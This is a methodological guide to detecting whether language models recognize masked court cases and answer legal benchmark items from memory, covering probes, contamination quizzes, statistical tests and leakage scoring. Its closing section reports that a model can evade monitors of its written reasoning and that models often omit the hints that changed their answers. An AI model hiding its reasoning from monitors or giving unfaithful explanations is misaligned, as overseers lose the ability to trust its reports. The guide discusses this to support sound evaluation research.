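### Why landmark cases are the hardest to hide

Landmark constitutional cases are easier to recognize because there are few of them, people have written about them extensively, and their facts tend to be unusual.

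The fewer cases a model has memorized, the fewer details it needs to single one out. Suppose that a model has memorized 300 landmark cases and that the shares from the seaside example apply to them too. The three details that the legal question needed (free speech, a town and a fine) together fit 1 case in 300. They would leave 100 possibilities among all 30,000 decisions, but only about one among the landmark cases. Even if the test maker deleted every irrelevant detail, the remaining ones might still match only one case that the model has memorized.

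People have summarized cases like *Tinker* so many times, often in a paragraph about as long as a test item, that a new paraphrase probably resembles many texts the model has already seen. This is another reason not to expect much from rewording.

The unusual facts that make a case recognizable are often the ones needed to decide it. In *Youngstown*, the steel-mill case, a test maker can remove Truman's name, the Korean War and the word "steel". This leaves a president who, without authorization from the legislature, took over a major industry to keep it running. Those facts are close to the minimum needed to ask whether he had the power to do so, and they are still recognizable as *Youngstown*.

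No study has measured how often current models recognize items like this, so we can only estimate the rate from other material. GPT-4o could name Apple, Meta and Microsoft from every masked earnings call, and GPT-4 could identify most of the people in the Wikipedia biographies from a paragraph. Both models are old, so it seems sensible to assume that a current model will recognize most masked landmark cases until a test of that model shows otherwise. For ordinary decisions, the rate could be anywhere between the Swiss result and the 31% for small companies, or higher.

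Fame can also lead a model to mistake one case for another. For example, a test item might be based on a little-known ruling that let a school ban political badges after several fights. A model might take it for *Tinker*, recall that the pupils won, and answer that the ban was unconstitutional. The test maker would attribute the mistake to poor legal reasoning, when the model had remembered a different case. Similarly, a model might recognize the dispute in the flag-salute cases but recall the wrong one of two opposite rulings.

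## Testing whether a model still recognizes the case

A test maker can check how often a model recognizes a set of masked cases by using recognition probes, in which the test maker separately asks the model to identify the real case behind a masked text. Probes are easy to run, but their results are easy to misread because a model can correctly guess a case it never learned or fail to name one it remembers.

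### Three kinds of probe

The probes should run in separate sessions from the legal test, on the same model with web search off. Asking for the case name first would prompt the model to try to recall the case before it answers the legal question, and asking afterwards would let it use its own legal reasoning as a clue to the name.

For the masked item based on *Gobitis*, the 1940 flag-salute case, the probes might look like this:

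| Probe | Example | What it misses | What can look like recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the case | "This text describes a real court case. Which one? Give up to five guesses, most likely first." | Cases the model remembers without their names | Naming the most famous case of that kind |
| Pick from a list | "Which of these four cases does the text describe?" | Cases the model knows only by their facts | Ruling out the options that don't fit |
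| Supply missing details | "In what year did the court rule, and by what vote?" | Cases the model remembers only in outline | Working out the year from the facts |

A correct name is the strongest evidence that the model recognizes the case, because it could have named thousands of others. Allowing five guesses helps when the model confuses similar cases, such as *Gobitis* and *Barnette*.

Picking a name from a list is easier than producing one. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, used this kind of probe on masked news about large US companies. They gave several models 400 masked texts, each with four companies of similar size from the same sector to choose from. The commercial models picked the right company for 62% to 74% of the texts. A guess based only on how often each company appears in the news would have been right for 28%.

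For the wrong options, Dehkordi and colleagues chose companies that had been in the news about as much as the right one. With randomly chosen companies, the same guess would have been right 36% of the time. For a court case, the wrong options should come from the same court, period and area of law as the right one, and be about equally famous.

A model may also pick from a list when it recognizes nothing. Demir replaced the correct holding in 1,670 CaseHOLD questions with a wrong one and added the option "none of these". The six models that write text still chose one of the wrong holdings in 38% to 86% of those questions.

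Asking the model for missing details works even when it never learned the case's name, for example because the court published the case under initials. But some details are easy to guess. A protest with armbands during a war suggests the late 1960s. When nine justices vote, only five splits are possible, from 9–0 to 5–4. The year and the vote together are harder to guess than either alone. The outcome is a poor detail to ask for, because the model may work it out from the law.

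### Asking for the case, not the person

The probe should ask which case the text describes, not who the pupil or prisoner was. As with the Swiss rulings, a model may know a case well without knowing the parties' names. Questions about people can also lead a model to refuse, as GPT-4 did in that study, and a correct answer could expose someone who has a right to privacy.

Many case names contain a private person's name, so the scoring should also accept a docket number, a citation or a description such as "the 1940 flag-salute case".

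### Scoring the answers

The test maker should fix the scoring rules before running the probe and sort every response into one of these groups:

- **Correct case.** This includes misspellings, short forms and lower-court decisions in the same dispute.
- **Related case.** An example is *Barnette* for *Gobitis*.
- **Unrelated case.**
- **No guess.** The model says that it doesn't know.
- **Refusal.** The model declines to identify the case, for instance on privacy grounds.

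Related cases need their own group because a model that mistakes *Gobitis* for *Barnette* would recall the opposite result. Refusals also need a separate group because they don't show whether the model recognizes the case.

Automatic name matching accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. Nyffenegger and colleagues' last-name scorer accepted "Mill" for "Miller". *Anonymization and Information Loss*, the study of masked financial texts, counted a company as identified if the guess scored at least 75 out of 100 for similarity to the real name. By that rule, "United States v. Winstar" would match *United States v. Windsor*, an unrelated case, but "Gobitis" alone would not match *Minersville School District v. Gobitis*.

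A language model can do better at matching case names. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether two names, such as "House v. Mayo" with and without its citation, referred to the same case. They compared its early judgments with the correct answers and added examples of its typical mistakes to the instructions. If there are only a few hundred items, a person can check every answer.

A test that asks a model to fill in missing details can give partial credit, using a measure from *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025). The paper tried to restore masked passages in 127 European human rights judgments, and it measured the share of words in each guess that appeared in the original, as well as counting exact matches. The attacking system could search background documents, so its success rate would not measure a model's memory.

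The same model can give different answers to the same question, so each probe should run several times. A model that names a case in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of naming it at least once in five runs (1 − 0.7⁵). More runs also give the model more chances to guess correctly by luck, so the test maker has to use the same number of runs for every comparison.

### Two reference points

A recognition rate means little without knowing the highest and lowest rates the probe could plausibly produce.

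Running the probe on the unmasked text shows the most the probe can detect. If the text includes the case name, the model should be able to repeat it, so any failures come from refusals or scoring errors. The comparison is more informative for details the text leaves out. Suppose a model gives the right vote for 45% of cases from the full text with only the vote removed, and for 43% from the masked text. Masking has then barely reduced the model's recall, though the 43% may look like a partial success on its own.

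Control cases, which the model cannot have learned, show how often guessing looks like recognition. They can be real cases decided after the model's knowledge cutoff or invented cases that were never published. The person who masks the test cases should also mask the controls, in the same way. Recent cases work only if the dispute itself is new, since a model may know an older dispute from the lower courts, as with *Rahimi*.

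Nyffenegger and colleagues used a simpler comparison, scoring random names and the most common English names against the right answers. This measures how well blind guessing does, but not what a model can infer from the text.

A model can infer who a masked text is about even if it has never seen the text. *Anonymization and Information Loss* used transcripts of company calls from after GPT-4o mini's knowledge cutoff, so the model could not have learned them. After ordinary software had masked the names and numbers, the model still named 67% of the companies, presumably from what it already knew about them.

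The study's other masking method, which rewrites any text that a model can still identify, reduced the share of companies that a model could name to 9%. The true share may be higher, because the method rewrites texts to pass this kind of test. A test maker who edits items until a probe fails should measure the final recognition rate with a different probe.

### A worked example

Suppose a test maker runs the naming probe on 200 masked constitutional cases, the same 200 cases unmasked, and 100 control cases decided after the model's cutoff. The numbers here are invented.

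| Response | Masked cases | Unmasked cases | Control cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct case | 58 | 190 | 1 |
| Related case | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| Unrelated case | 96 | 0 | 54 |
| No guess | 24 | 0 | 30 |
| Refusal | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 100 |

The recognition rate is 58/200, or 29%. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions that Dehkordi and colleagues also used, gives a 95% interval of 23% to 36%. If the model recognized every case it refused to name, the rate would be 68/200, or 34%.

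The reference points support this reading. The probe works, since it detected 95% of the unmasked cases. The model named only one control case correctly, and that case is worth checking because the dispute may have been in the news before the cutoff. The model named related cases slightly more often for the controls (9%) than for the masked items (6%), so its related-case answers are probably guesses.

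An average recognition rate of 29% can hide large differences between groups of cases. Suppose 40 of the 200 cases are landmarks, and the model recognized 34 of them (85%) but only 24 of the other 160 (15%). The test maker should report the rates for the two groups separately.

The list probe needs a correction for guessing. Suppose that the model picks the right case from four options for 110 of the 200 masked cases (55%) and for 30 of the 100 controls (30%). If it always picks correctly when it recognizes a case, and otherwise guesses as well as it does on the controls, the share it recognizes is:

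(0.55 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.36

The 95% interval runs from about 23% to 49%. It is wider than the naming probe's interval because the guessing rate is an estimate from only 100 cases. The higher figure may mean that the model recognized some cases it could not name, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

The same correction turns the 62% to 74% in the company study into 47% to 64%. Even that may be too high, because the 28% baseline is for someone who guesses without reading the text. A reader who had never seen the news might still work out from its content that it described a chip maker and not a software company.

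### When the model recognizes nothing

Even if a model recognizes none of the cases in a test, its true recognition rate may not be zero. *Missing data as data* credits the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the rule of thumb that if something never happens in *n* observations, a 95% interval for its true rate runs from 0 to 3/*n*. The true rate could therefore be as high as 1.5% after no recognitions in 200 cases, or 7.5% after none in 40 landmark cases.

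The rule comes from finding the highest recognition rate at which a run of zeros would still be unsurprising. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no recognitions in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* close to 3/*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the same reasoning works for other confidence levels. For 99%, the limit is about 4.6/*n*, or 2.3% for 200 cases.

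*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, says the approximation is meant for samples of more than 30. It also recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harms before trusting a count of zero. The same applies to probes, because if a model refused to answer any of the 200 questions, the test maker would count no recognitions but learn nothing about the model's memory.

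### Quizzes on the original wording

Researchers who study contamination (the presence of test material in a model's training data) often check instead whether the model remembers the exact words of a test question.

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, gave models a multiple-choice question with five options: the original text from a published dataset, three versions in which GPT-4 replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of the provided options". For instance, the original might say that a hotel chain "has announced it is investing" £35 million, and a paraphrase that it "has revealed it is allocating" the money. Since all the versions mean the same thing, a model that keeps picking the original has probably seen it before.

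Models also favour certain positions in a list, so Golchin and Surdeanu first ran the quiz without the original text. On 100 news items, GPT-4 chose option A 29 times and "none" 71 times, and never chose B, C or D. When they put the original text in position B, GPT-4 chose B 88 times. They repeated this for each position the model tended to avoid and reported the best result and a lower figure corrected for guessing with the formula above.

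To check the method, researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets and quizzed them on 100 items. When the models had trained on all 100, the quiz detected 70% to 87% of the items. When they had trained on none, it wrongly flagged at most 5% of the items. Asking the models to continue each text from its opening words detected only 0% to 1%, even when they had trained on all 100. A model may therefore recognize wording that it cannot reproduce.

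### A control for the quiz

In the quiz, a model may prefer the original without remembering it, because a text with synonyms swapped in can sound less natural. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, tested this with 200 published descriptions of places and 200 similar unpublished ones. For each, they made three near-copies with slightly different coordinates and distances. Because GPT-6 Luna chose the first option 97% of the time, they put the original in each of the four positions in turn and averaged the results.

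GPT-6 Luna preferred the original for 47.2% of the published descriptions, well above the 25% expected by chance. But it also did so for 47.2% of the unpublished ones, so something in the text other than its familiarity must have caused the preference. The decision model Jev preferred the original for 38.5% of the published descriptions and 31.0% of the unpublished ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the unpublished descriptions, both models would have seemed to remember the dataset.

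### The quiz on tax law

In 2026, *Reasoners or Translators?* adapted the quiz to SARA, a public dataset of short invented tax cases. The model receives the tax rules and a story about a taxpayer, then answers a yes-or-no question or calculates the tax due. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the paraphrases for the quiz.

The estimated share of SARA that models had memorized ranged from 24.5–29% for GPT-4o to 90.5–92% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models with higher estimates also tended to answer more of the yes-or-no questions correctly. *Reasoners or Translators?* acknowledges that this correlation doesn't show that memory caused the higher scores. Stronger models may be better both at tax law and at noticing which version a machine has paraphrased. The main text reports no control quiz with unpublished cases, which would help separate the two explanations.

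The study also introduced a synthetic test set, SARA+, to check whether models could handle cases they had not seen. SARA+ changes the numbers in the stories, the numbers in the tax rules, or both. A program that encodes the rules calculated the new answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to yes-or-no questions that require a calculation.

| Model | Quiz estimate of memorized items | Original | Numbers in story changed | Numbers in rules changed | Both changed |
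|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92% | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 67–73% | 96 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60–63% | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56–61% | 98 | 84 | 85 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31–37% | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29% | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |

The models with high quiz estimates lost 10 points or more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o lost nothing. We would expect this if the stronger models had partly relied on remembered answers. But the new answers may also be harder to calculate. The changed amounts are probably less round, and the false amounts in the new stories differ from the right ones by only 1% to 5%, so a rough estimate is not enough. When the models only translated the stories into code and a program did the calculation, most scores changed little. GPT-5, for example, scored 95 on all four versions.

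For questions that needed no calculation, the study paraphrased the stories without changing the facts. No model lost more than three points, and GPT-5.2 gained six. Models that remember SARA's wording evidently don't need it to answer correctly.

### Rewording law questions in MMLU

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) seems to contradict this. The study used 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4o rewrote each question twice, once as a paraphrase and once describing the people and things in it indirectly instead of naming them. Six models then answered the original and both rewrites.

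On the law questions, average accuracy fell 19.8 points, from 63.5% with the original wording to 43.7% with indirect descriptions. It fell by the same amount on ethics questions, but by only 2.1 points on history questions. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that the models rely on familiar wording.

The result is weak evidence of memory. An indirect description adds a step, because the reader has to work out what it refers to before applying the law. The rewriting may also have blurred a detail that decided the answer. There were only about 17 law questions, so the loss amounts to three or four questions per model. The reported averages are also inconsistent. The average loss across all subjects is 7.0 points in one table and 11.5 in another, although both tables cover the same models and nearly equal numbers of questions per subject.

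Masking a court case replaces names with descriptions in much the same way, so it too can lower a score just by making the text harder to understand.

Reddy M and Karmakar also removed one word from each of 513 MMLU questions and asked the models to fill it in. The models restored the exact word 47% of the time on average. The study compares this with the near-zero chance of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary. But a model can complete "the First ____ protects freedom of speech" without having seen the question before. The fair comparison would be the models' score on unpublished questions with a word removed.

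### Why a failed probe does not rule out memory

Remembering the wording of a text and recognizing a case are different abilities. If a test maker writes a new summary of *Tinker*, no model will have seen its sentences, so a model quizzed on the wording would show no memory of it. The model could still recognize the case from the armbands. A model might also pick out a genuine sentence from an obscure opinion without knowing who won.

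Wording probes can miss content that was in the training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviewed earlier experiments, found that models usually have to see a text many times before they can repeat it, and concluded that contamination doesn't always lead to word-for-word memory. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), a probe that asked models to fill in a missing answer option failed to reveal which models had learned the test in another language. A model could likewise learn a European human rights case from a French judgment and fail a quiz on the English version.

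Naming probes have a similar weakness, because a model may fail to name a case it still remembers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Larger models may differ, but repeated failure to name a case would not prove that a model had forgotten it.

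A list probe may catch some of these cases because the model doesn't have to produce the name itself. It would still miss a model that has learned only the rule from a case. Such a model might know that pupils can refuse to salute the flag without connecting this to any particular family, town or year.

A probe showing that a model recognizes a case doesn't prove that the model used its memory to answer, as Demir's CaseHOLD results showed. Dehkordi and colleagues found that showing one model the company names did not improve its predictions, even though it had recognized 74% of the masked companies.

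## Testing whether recall still decides the answer

A model can recognize a masked case and still decide it by applying the law. A model that knows the pupils won in *Tinker* may also be able to work out why a silent protest deserves protection, and would then give the same answer without remembering the result. To find out whether recall decided the answer, a test maker has to change something and see whether the answer changes.

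A higher score on recognized cases than on unrecognized ones doesn't prove that the model answered from memory. Suppose a naming probe finds that a model recognizes 58 of 200 masked cases, and the model answers 53 of those correctly (91%) and 105 of the other 142 (74%). Memory could explain the gap, but the recognized cases may also be easier. Most of them are probably landmarks, which teachers often choose because they state a rule clearly. A model that had learned the rules well but forgotten every result might show the same gap.

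### Reading the probe and the score together

Comparing the model's scores on the same cases with and without masking, alongside the recognition rate, is more informative than the recognition rate alone.

| Recognition after masking | Score after masking | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Still high | Unchanged | The masking failed to hide the cases, so recall may have decided many answers or none |
| Still high | Lower | The masking probably removed legal information or made the text harder to follow |
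| Much lower | Unchanged | The model probably didn't need recall to reach its original score |
| Much lower | Lower | The model lost access to its memory, to legal information, or to both |

An unchanged score is easy to misread because it can mean either that the model reasons from the law or that it still recognizes the cases. If a test maker replaces the names in 200 landmark cases and the score stays at 88%, but the model can still name most of the cases, the experiment hasn't tested whether the model reasons from the law.

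An unchanged score can have other explanations even when recognition falls sharply. The model may still recall cases it cannot name, or the text may still contain cues to the outcome. The model may also have answered from memory before masking and from the text afterwards, since both usually lead to the same answer, as in Demir's comparison of four versions of each passage. This last possibility does little to undermine the masked test, because the masked score would still come from reading the text.

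### Comparing the same cases before and after masking

The two versions of an item should differ only in what the masking removed. If the unmasked version is the court's own opinion and the masked one is a short summary, the score may fall because the summary leaves things out. Each version needs a separate session so that the model cannot carry an answer over.

The test maker then sorts the cases by whether the model answered each version correctly. In this invented example, the score on 200 older cases falls from 88% to 79%.

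| | Right after masking | Wrong after masking |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before masking** | 150 | 26 |
| **Wrong before masking** | 8 | 16 |

The model got 150 cases right both before and after masking, 26 only before, and 8 only after, so its total fell from 176 to 158. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 34 cases that the model got right in one version and wrong in the other. The other 166 had the same result both times, so they give no information about a difference between the versions.

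If masking made no difference to accuracy, each of the 34 changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 26 to 8 would be about 0.3%, so the drop is very unlikely to be luck. A common version of the test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models, takes *b* losses and *c* gains and calculates:

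χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (|26 − 8| − 1)² / 34 = 8.5

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

This formula is an approximation and becomes unreliable when few answers change. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to coin-toss probabilities when there are fewer than 20 changes. For small samples, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a variant called mid-*p*, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, because the ordinary exact test is too conservative and misses some real differences.

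A lopsided split can still be due to chance. *BanglishDepYT* (2026) compared two versions of a program that detects signs of depression in Bengali comments. On 150 comments, the new version corrected 17 of the old one's mistakes and made 9 new ones. If the two versions were equally accurate, a difference this large would still arise by chance about 17% of the time.

Models also change some answers even when the text is unchanged. Random changes tend to cancel out in the score, but they add to both *b* and *c* and make a real effect harder to detect. Running the unmasked items twice shows how many random changes to expect.

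McNemar's test can show that masking lowered the score, but not why. Someone with legal training should read the 26 lost cases and check whether each masked text still contains everything needed to answer. If the masking turned "public school" into "school", the model may have been right to change its answer.

### Separating lost memory from lost legal information

Control cases allow a test maker to estimate how much of the drop comes from damage to the text. Masking cannot take away a memory of the outcome that the model never had, but it can still remove legal information or make the text harder to read. If masking does about as much damage to the older cases as to the controls, subtracting the controls' drop leaves the part due to memory:

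(older cases before − older cases after) − (controls before − controls after)

Suppose the test maker masks 100 control cases in the same way as the 200 older ones.

| | Before masking | After masking | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older cases | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Control cases | 74% | 70% | 4 |
| Difference | | | 5 |

About 4 of the 9 points would then come from damage to the text, and 5 from recall that the masking prevented. Those 5 points don't include recall that survived the masking. If the model still recognizes 29% of the older cases, memory may also account for part of the remaining 79%.

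The 5 points are also very uncertain. Suppose the controls' score fell because the model lost 11 correct answers and gained 7. The standard error of a drop, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is the square root of:

[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²] / *n*

This gives standard errors of 2.8 points for the older cases and 4.2 for the controls. The combined standard error is √(2.8² + 4.2²), or about 5 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 15. The result is compatible with a large memory effect and with none, even though McNemar's test clearly detected the drop in the older cases.

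Adding more older cases wouldn't solve this, because the 100 controls alone contribute about 8 points of uncertainty either way. If answers changed at the same rates, the test maker would need about 520 cases in each group to distinguish an observed difference of 5 points from chance, and nearly 1,100 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

Control cases are scarce for new models. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that model's knowledge cutoff is March 2026, so a test maker working in December 2026 has only about eight months of later rulings. The US Supreme Court decides roughly 60 argued cases a year, and many of them aren't constitutional. A small team will often have to report a wide interval or add cases from other courts, which makes the control cases less similar to the cases from before the cutoff.

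### Are the two groups comparable?

The subtraction works only if masking damages both groups equally. Recent cases may involve social media or phone searches, where a technical detail can matter more than a place name. They may also be longer, or depend more on statutes whose titles the test maker has removed. Matching the groups by court, legal issue, length and share of cases the government won helps. Someone who masks the cases in random order, without knowing which group each belongs to, cannot treat the groups differently.

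In the example, the model scores 88% on the older cases and 74% on the controls before masking. Part of that gap may come from memory and part from harder questions among the controls. The gap also makes it doubtful that damage to the text would lower both scores by the same number of points. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50%, the controls started 24 points above chance and lost 4 of them, or one sixth. If damage to the text also removed one sixth of the older cases' 38-point lead over chance, that would be 6.3 points, leaving 2.7 for memory rather than the 5 left by assuming equal drops. Both calculations are reasonable, so a test maker should report both when the starting scores are far apart.

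Cases decided shortly before the training cutoff would resemble the controls more closely. But a model may have seen little about them, so they would be a weaker test of how well masking hides a case like *Tinker*.

If the model knows control cases from the lower courts, as with *Rahimi*, masking would take away some useful memory from the controls too. Subtracting their drop would then make the effect of recall look too small.

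### Changing the fact that decides the case

Another approach is the reversed-fact test. The test maker changes one decisive fact so that the law requires the opposite of the historical ruling, then checks whether the model follows the new text or repeats that ruling.

In the flag-salute cases, the fact to change can be who runs the school, because *Barnette* binds public schools but not private academies. The reversed item might read:

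> The trustees of a private academy, which receives no public money, decided on their own to require pupils to salute the national flag every day. Two pupils refused because they believed their scripture forbade it. The academy expelled them, and their father sued. Did the expulsions violate the US Constitution as courts interpret it today?

The correct answer is now no. The words "on their own" are necessary because a state law ordering private schools to hold the ceremony could make the Constitution apply again. The item must also leave out West Virginia's threat to prosecute the parents, because that would be an act of the state.

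The original and reversed items have to be scored together, because *Gobitis* and *Barnette* ended in opposite ways.

| Public school | Private academy | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | No violation | The model followed the changed fact |
| Violation | Violation | It may have recalled *Barnette*, missed the change, or not known that the rule covers only the state |
| No violation | No violation | It may have recalled *Gobitis* or favoured that answer |
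| No violation | Violation | Neither ruling nor current law explains this; it may have guessed |

Counting a pair as correct only when both answers are right also removes the advantage of guessing the more common result. A model that always answers "violation" gets half the items right but none of the pairs.

A failed pair doesn't prove that memory was responsible. To check, the test maker can make the same kind of change in unfamiliar disputes, such as an invented case about pupils who refuse to recite a poem praising the governor. If the model follows the changed fact in 45 of 50 unfamiliar pairs but only 32 of 50 landmark pairs, it evidently knows the rule and can notice the change, so the old rulings are probably affecting its answers in the landmark cases.

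A model that passes may still rely on memory when the facts haven't changed. It can recognize *Barnette*, notice the private academy, and correct the remembered answer. Passing shows that the model reads the text and doesn't repeat the ruling blindly. The private academy also makes the question easier in one respect, because the model doesn't have to consider whether the salute forces anyone to declare a belief.

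A subtler change would keep that issue relevant. For example, the school might let pupils stay silent but expel two of them for shouting during the ceremony. The answer is then less certain and depends on how badly they disrupted the ceremony.

No court has ruled on the altered facts, so the historical ruling can no longer serve as the answer key. A lawyer who knows the country's constitutional law, and who didn't write the change, must certify the new answer. It is safer to have two such lawyers answer independently, without seeing the intended answer, and to drop the item if they disagree or if either thinks a good judge could rule the other way.

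A language model can draft the changes but shouldn't certify them. *PROSE* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash to rewrite the facts of criminal cases so that the charge no longer holds, while changing as little else as possible. It requires new facts to fit the story and forbids phrases such as "not guilty" that would reveal the result. These are good rules for constitutional items too. But the same model also reviews the rewritten cases, so its legal errors may pass review.

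The opposite test changes a fact that should not affect the answer. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) does this with real judgments to look for bias, and sends each version in a separate query so that the model cannot compare them. In the flag-salute item, the pupils could be 13 and 11 instead of 12 and 10. If the model's answer changes, its answers to the reversed items may be just as unstable.

### Scoring the claims in an explanation

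With the methods described so far, researchers infer the use of memory from changes in the answer. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for it in the model's explanation. They study forecasting tests on events whose outcomes are already known. The model has to predict as if it were an earlier date, so anything it mentions from after that date is a leak.

The method splits the explanation into separate factual claims and finds the earliest date on which each could have been publicly known. Some claims need no search, such as definitions, which are always safe, and statements of the outcome, which are always leaks. For other claims, the method checks dates against outside sources where necessary, because models sometimes give a date that is too early. In a question about whether Elon Musk would be punished for a 2018 tweet, a model dated claims about his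 settlement to late August instead of 29 September.

The method then measures how much each claim affects the prediction by showing the model different combinations of claims. Suppose a model predicting the outcome of *Barnette* as of early 1943 makes two claims. One is that three justices had said in 1942 that *Gobitis* was wrong, which people knew at the time. The other is that the Court ruled for the pupils in June 1943, which is a leak. The percentages in this example are invented.

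| Claims shown to the model | Predicted chance that the pupils win |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| The 1942 statement | 70% |
| The 1943 ruling | 90% |
| Both | 90% |

The ruling adds 40 points when it comes first and 20 when it comes second, for an average of 30. The 1942 statement adds 20 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, for an average of 10. These averages are called Shapley values, and they add up to the whole rise from 50% to 90%. With *n* claims there are 2ⁿ combinations, so Zhang, Chen and Stadie test them all only for eight claims or fewer and otherwise use a sample.

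The final score is the share of the claims' total influence that comes from leaked claims. Zhang, Chen and Stadie call it the Shapley-weighted Decision-Critical Leakage Rate, or Shapley-DCLR:

Shapley-DCLR = Σ |φᵢ| × ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim *i*, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim is leaked and 0 if it isn't. The vertical bars remove minus signs, so a claim that lowers the prediction counts as much as one that raises it. In the example, the score is 30 / (30 + 10) = 75%.

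To check for false alarms, the researchers used 827 control questions whose outcomes became known after the cutoff of all three models they tested. Without web search, the average score was between 0.2% and 0.6%, which they attribute to invented claims that happened to carry late dates. On 1,942 questions that the models could have seen answered in training, the average was between 1.0% and 5.2%. The low scores on the control questions mean that the method rarely reports a leak where none is possible, but they don't show how many real leaks it misses.

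Web search invalidated the controls even with a date filter. It returned pages with later information, which raised the controls' scores to between 16.7% and 18.5%.

### What the method found in legal cases

Zhang, Chen and Stadie also asked one model, Qwen3.5-35B, to predict whether the party bringing the appeal would win in 100 US court cases. The prompt included the case names, so this was not a test of masking. Without web search, leaked claims accounted for 11.7% of the influence on the prediction on average, and the most influential claim was a leak in 17% of cases.

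In a second version, the model reviewed its own claims, removed those it judged to be leaks, and rebuilt its prediction from the rest. Leakage fell to 5.6%, but the prediction score barely changed, from 0.815 to 0.813 out of 1. Zhang, Chen and Stadie conclude that memory contributed almost nothing to legal predictions.

That conclusion is plausible for most of these cases, since a model that remembered the outcomes should have scored much closer to 1. By this measure, always answering 50% would score 0.75. But the model can still remember a claim after it has been deleted from an explanation. As with masking, the unchanged score could mean that recall never affected the answers or that it still did, undetected.

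Some cases are also much more extreme than the average. Joyce Hargress had appealed against the denial of her disability benefits, and the model had to predict the result as of 29 December 2017. All five claims in its explanation described the court's later decision against her, so the leakage score was 100%. The model gave her no chance of winning. After it replaced the five claims with facts from before the decision, it gave her a 15% chance. Both predictions correctly favoured her losing, so a test that checked only the predicted winner would have missed the difference.

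Zhang, Chen and Stadie treat this as recall of the known outcome. That is the natural reading, but it is uncertain because the model dated the court's decision 11 January 2018 instead of 27 February. The model may have remembered the result and got the date wrong, or it may have expected the appeal to fail and invented a decision to match. The leakage score does not distinguish between these explanations.

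Zhang, Chen and Stadie describe the 100 cases as Supreme Court cases, but in this one Hargress appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

Anyone applying the method to masked cases would have to remove the case name from the prompt. Zhang, Chen and Stadie kept it there when they tested combinations of legal claims. With the name present, a model that remembers the ruling could give the same prediction whichever claims it saw, and the method would give that memory little weight even if it decided the answer.

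The dating rule also works only for items that ask for the law as it stood at the time of the case. If an item asks for today's law, the answer can legitimately include the rule from *Barnette*, even though it dates from the ruling itself. For those items, a test maker could instead flag claims about the dispute that the masked text doesn't contain, such as the family's name or the vote.

### What explanations leave out

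A model's explanation can omit what decided its answer, and a method that examines only written claims will then miss it. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often evade a monitor that reads its written reasoning when it has an incentive to, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. Google avoids training its models directly against such monitors so that the written reasoning stays useful for spotting misbehaviour.

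Telling a model not to use its memory of a case may encourage it to leave that memory out of its explanation. Zhang, Chen and Stadie instruct the model not to use any information from after the chosen date. The model may obey, or it may use the outcome without mentioning it, so an explanation that omits the outcome doesn't show whether the model used it.

The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models often did not mention what had changed their answers. Researchers added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the exact rates may differ for current models.

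An explanation can still have value if it doesn't mention the hint. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a reply by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness.

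This makes the explanation more useful for understanding how a model argues, but it doesn't help detect recall. A model that has memorised that the pupils won *Tinker* might select the facts that favour them and cite only rules that predate the decision. Every claim would pass the date check, and the leakage score would be zero.

Leaked claims about the real case show recall much more reliably than their absence rules it out. If an explanation of a masked item gives the real vote or the pupils' real names, the model has almost certainly recognized the case, and the test maker can set that item aside for closer study. If it contains no such claim, the test maker still needs the control cases and the reversed facts, because both rely on the model's answers and not on whether it explains them honestly.

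## What to do with cases that stay recognizable

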